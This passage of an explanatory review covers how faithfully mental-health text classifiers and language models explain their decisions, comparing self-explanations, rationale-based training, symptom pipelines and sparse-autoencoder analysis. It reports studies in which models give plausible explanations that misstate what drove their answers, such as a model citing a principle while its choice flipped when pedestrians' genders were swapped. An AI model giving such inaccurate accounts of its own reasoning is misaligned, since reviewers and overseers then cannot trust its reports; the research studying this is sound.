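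The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, suppose a model flags the pet post and explains that the writer seems to feel unneeded. An observer then predicts whether it would also flag a version that mentions the move to Lisbon. The researchers used other language models as observers and calculated

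gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 76% with them, the error rate falls from 30% to 24%, a gain of 0.06 ÷ 0.30, or 20%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped observers more than explanations by other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some useful information about themselves that outsiders lack.

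But most of the observers' errors remained, and 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it chose to swerve. Similarly, a suicide classifier's explanation could attribute a flag to hopelessness, even though the classifier would drop the flag if someone removed a swear word.

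Other tests have been less favourable. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the concepts that most affected three models' answers with those the models mentioned in their explanations, and found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes models as unreliable when they explain which changes would alter their answers. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) cites an earlier comparison in which attributions were more faithful than explanations that models gave when prompted.

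These findings are compatible, because explanations can improve predictions on average and still leave out the decisive detail in a particular case. A reviewer with one post and one explanation can't tell whether that detail is missing. Mayne and colleagues also mostly used short profiles built from a fixed list of facts, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Posts contain many more details that could affect a decision, including tone and swearing.

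Mental-health studies often test whether explanations are plausible rather than whether they are faithful to the model's reasoning. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) measures how well models' explanations match clinical reasoning, phrase by phrase and symptom by symptom, but calls this "faithfulness". *Rethinking Large Language Models in Mental Health Applications* (2023) warned that model-generated explanations are not sufficient on their own. Running a self-explaining model on the four versions of each post would measure how it responds to keywords and meaning without relying on its explanations.

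### Training on human rationales

Another approach is to show the classifier which words experts consider evidence. One method adds a second penalty during training:

total loss = label loss + attention loss

The label loss is high when the classifier predicts the wrong category, and the attention loss is high when its attention weights differ from the experts' marks. For the pet post, training would push the weights towards "all his toys" and "without me". This changes the classifier, but it might change only the attention weights, which may not show what determines the score.

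Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, used a simpler method on cancer pathology reports. Specialists had highlighted the words that supported a diagnosis, on average about 4% of a report. The researchers added each highlighted passage to the training data as a separate short text with the same label as its report. They then tested two versions of a transformer on 22,012 reports, one standard and one with an extra attention mechanism for phrases.

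| Training data | Standard: accuracy | Standard: macro-F1 | Phrase version: accuracy | Phrase version: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| Reports plus 96,679 rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Reports plus 96,679 more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |
| Rationales only | 0.801 | 0.437 | 0.780 | 0.426 |
| Reports without their rationales | 0.881 | 0.553 | 0.900 | 0.579 |

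Adding rationales helped a little, but adding the same number of ordinary reports helped more. When the researchers added only a few rationales for common cancers, overall performance generally fell. They recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal. Rationales did increase the overlap between the phrase version's attention and the experts' marks, though for one of that version's two attention mechanisms, extra reports increased it about as much.

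In the last row of the table, training on reports without the words that experts had marked as evidence lowered accuracy by at most 0.004. The reports may repeat the diagnosis elsewhere, or the classifiers may have learned other cues that predict it. Either way, a classifier can learn to predict the label without the marked words.

Adding short rationales could even make keyword dependence worse in a suicide classifier. If the training data includes "kill myself" as a complete text labelled "suicidal", the classifier learns that those words are enough for the label. The training data would also need examples in which similar words are harmless, such as the commute post. Whole edited sentences can provide these, and training on them improved one of the classifiers in the DECK study.

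Kamp and colleagues tested the attention penalty on 14 tasks, including recognizing sentiment, hate speech and arguments. They trained each of four models three times per task and counted an improvement as consistent if it held up when they resampled the three runs.

| Model | Tasks with a higher average score | Tasks with a consistent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 | 3 |
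| ModernBERT | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0 |

The best result was for BERT on recognizing arguments. The penalty raised its F1 by 14% on topics missing from the training data, but by only 1% on familiar topics. This would be expected if the experts' marks had made BERT less dependent on the vocabulary of particular topics. But ModernBERT, a newer model, and the other two models had no such gain on new topics.

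The researchers also expected training to benefit most from rationales with good sufficiency, meaning that the marked words alone keep the score high. They found no reliable link between sufficiency and improvement across datasets. For BERT, the correlation was in the expected direction (−0.49) but far from significant (p = 0.33), and for the other models it was weak or absent. Metzner and colleagues also got inconsistent results when they kept only rationales with good sufficiency. A developer therefore can't use this measure to choose which expert rationales to train on.

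In the hate-speech data, training generally worked better with every word that any annotator had marked than with only the words they all agreed on, which supports keeping the marks that annotators disagree about. Neither study used mental-health text or tested whether rationales made a classifier less dependent on violent or profane words.

### Finding symptoms before choosing a label

A symptom-based system makes its decision in stages:

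1. A model scores each sentence for symptoms on a fixed list, such as hopelessness, poor sleep or thoughts of death.
2. A rule or a simple second model combines the symptom scores into a label.
3. The display shows the symptoms that contributed most, each with the sentence in which the system found it.

This changes both the classifier and the explanation. If the label depends only on the symptom scores, the list of symptoms is a faithful account of the last step. A reviewer can also check the list easily, because a mistake such as "thoughts of death" displayed next to "This fucking commute is killing me" would be obvious.

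The mistake could still happen because the symptom detector is also a classifier. If its training data contains the same surface cues, it may respond to "killing" as an ordinary classifier would. An auditor would have to test each symptom detector with edited posts.

A fixed list also limits what the system can detect. The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire covers feelings of failure and thoughts of death, but not giving away possessions. A system restricted to the questionnaire's nine symptoms might respond to "Everyone will manage fine without me" but would have no symptom to match the mention of Biscuit's bed and toys.

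*CHiRPE* uses part of this design. It divides summaries of clinical interviews into segments by symptom, classifies each segment as high risk for psychosis or not, and takes a majority vote. For people it classifies as high risk, it displays the sentence with the highest average SHAP contribution. In one example, a sentence about constantly dwelling on past problems appears under the heading "Ideas of Guilt". The heading identifies the part of the interview and doesn't mean that the classifier detected guilt.

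The best evidence that symptoms help a classifier on new data is still the 2022 study *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*. Its models restricted to PHQ-9 symptoms often transferred better than ordinary BERT. This suggests that a symptom list can keep a classifier from relying on some shortcuts, but the evidence covers only depression and one platform.

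The restriction may reduce accuracy somewhat on familiar data. Kaliosis and colleagues had a Llama model estimate post-traumatic stress either as one total or as four symptom scores that they added together. With no extra background in the prompt, the correlation with patients' own questionnaire scores was 0.443 for the single total and 0.407 for the four scores. With better prompts, the correlations were 0.482 for the single total and 0.455 for the four scores. A clinic might reasonably accept a loss of that size for an explanation that staff can check. The comparison doesn't show how well either method would work on a new group of patients.

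### Looking inside the classifier

Researchers can also study a classifier's internal representations directly. Ghanadian and colleagues trained two copies of ALBERT, a small transformer, to detect suicidal thinking, then compared them. One copy learned from real Reddit posts, and the other from 30% of those posts plus posts ChatGPT wrote to cover neglected topics, such as immigration and family problems.

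ALBERT represents each token as 768 numbers, and a single number may play a part in representing many topics. To separate the topics, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rebuilds the 768 numbers from a list of 4,096 features:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Here x is the original set of numbers, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and b is a constant. Each wᵢ is a pattern of 768 numbers, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that pattern in x. Training penalizes both rebuilding errors and active features, so only a few features are active for any token. This makes each feature more likely to correspond to something a person can recognize, such as money problems.

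The researchers then averaged the feature strengths over posts about each topic and over a baseline of unrelated Reddit posts. They compared the two averages by cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (μₜ · μᵦ) ÷ (‖μₜ‖ ‖μᵦ‖)

where μₜ is the average for the topic and μᵦ is the average for the baseline. A distance of 0 means that both activate the same features in the same proportions. A distance near 1 means that they activate almost entirely different features.

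| Topic | Real posts only | With added topics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship problems | 0.178 | 0.513 | +0.334 |
| Financial crisis | 0.213 | 0.524 | +0.310 |
| Family issues | 0.199 | 0.466 | +0.266 |
| Anxiety | 0.049 | 0.268 | +0.218 |
| Anger | 0.033 | 0.237 | +0.204 |
| Immigration | 0.015 | 0.199 | +0.184 |
| Education | 0.077 | 0.125 | +0.048 |
| Hopelessness | 0.217 | 0.200 | −0.017 |
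| Unemployment | 0.903 | 0.824 | −0.079 |

Racism, bullying, perfectionism and bereavement also became more distinct, so the distance rose for 11 of the 13 topics. Ghanadian and colleagues suggest that hopelessness changed little because it overlaps with other risk factors, and that unemployment was already so distinct that its distance had little room to rise.

Some of the increase may come from writing style, because the topic posts in the test were synthetic and the baseline posts were real. The copy trained partly on ChatGPT's writing may have learned to recognize that style, which would move every topic away from the baseline. Style can't explain the whole increase, because the changes vary so much between topics. A baseline of synthetic posts about harmless subjects would help separate the effect of style from that of topic.

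A well-separated topic also may not affect the classifier's decision. Unemployment was by far the most distinct topic in both copies, but either copy could represent "this post is about a job loss" very clearly and give it no weight in the final score. Ghanadian and colleagues acknowledge that their distances don't establish causal importance, and propose strengthening or suppressing individual features to see whether the predictions change.

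The same intervention could test whether a classifier relies on swearing. A developer would look for a feature that is active on swear words, switch it off and run the four versions of each post again. If the keyword effect fell sharply and the meaning effect stayed the same, the classifier had been using that feature as a shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues used a similar approach on the attention heads that responded to actors' names.
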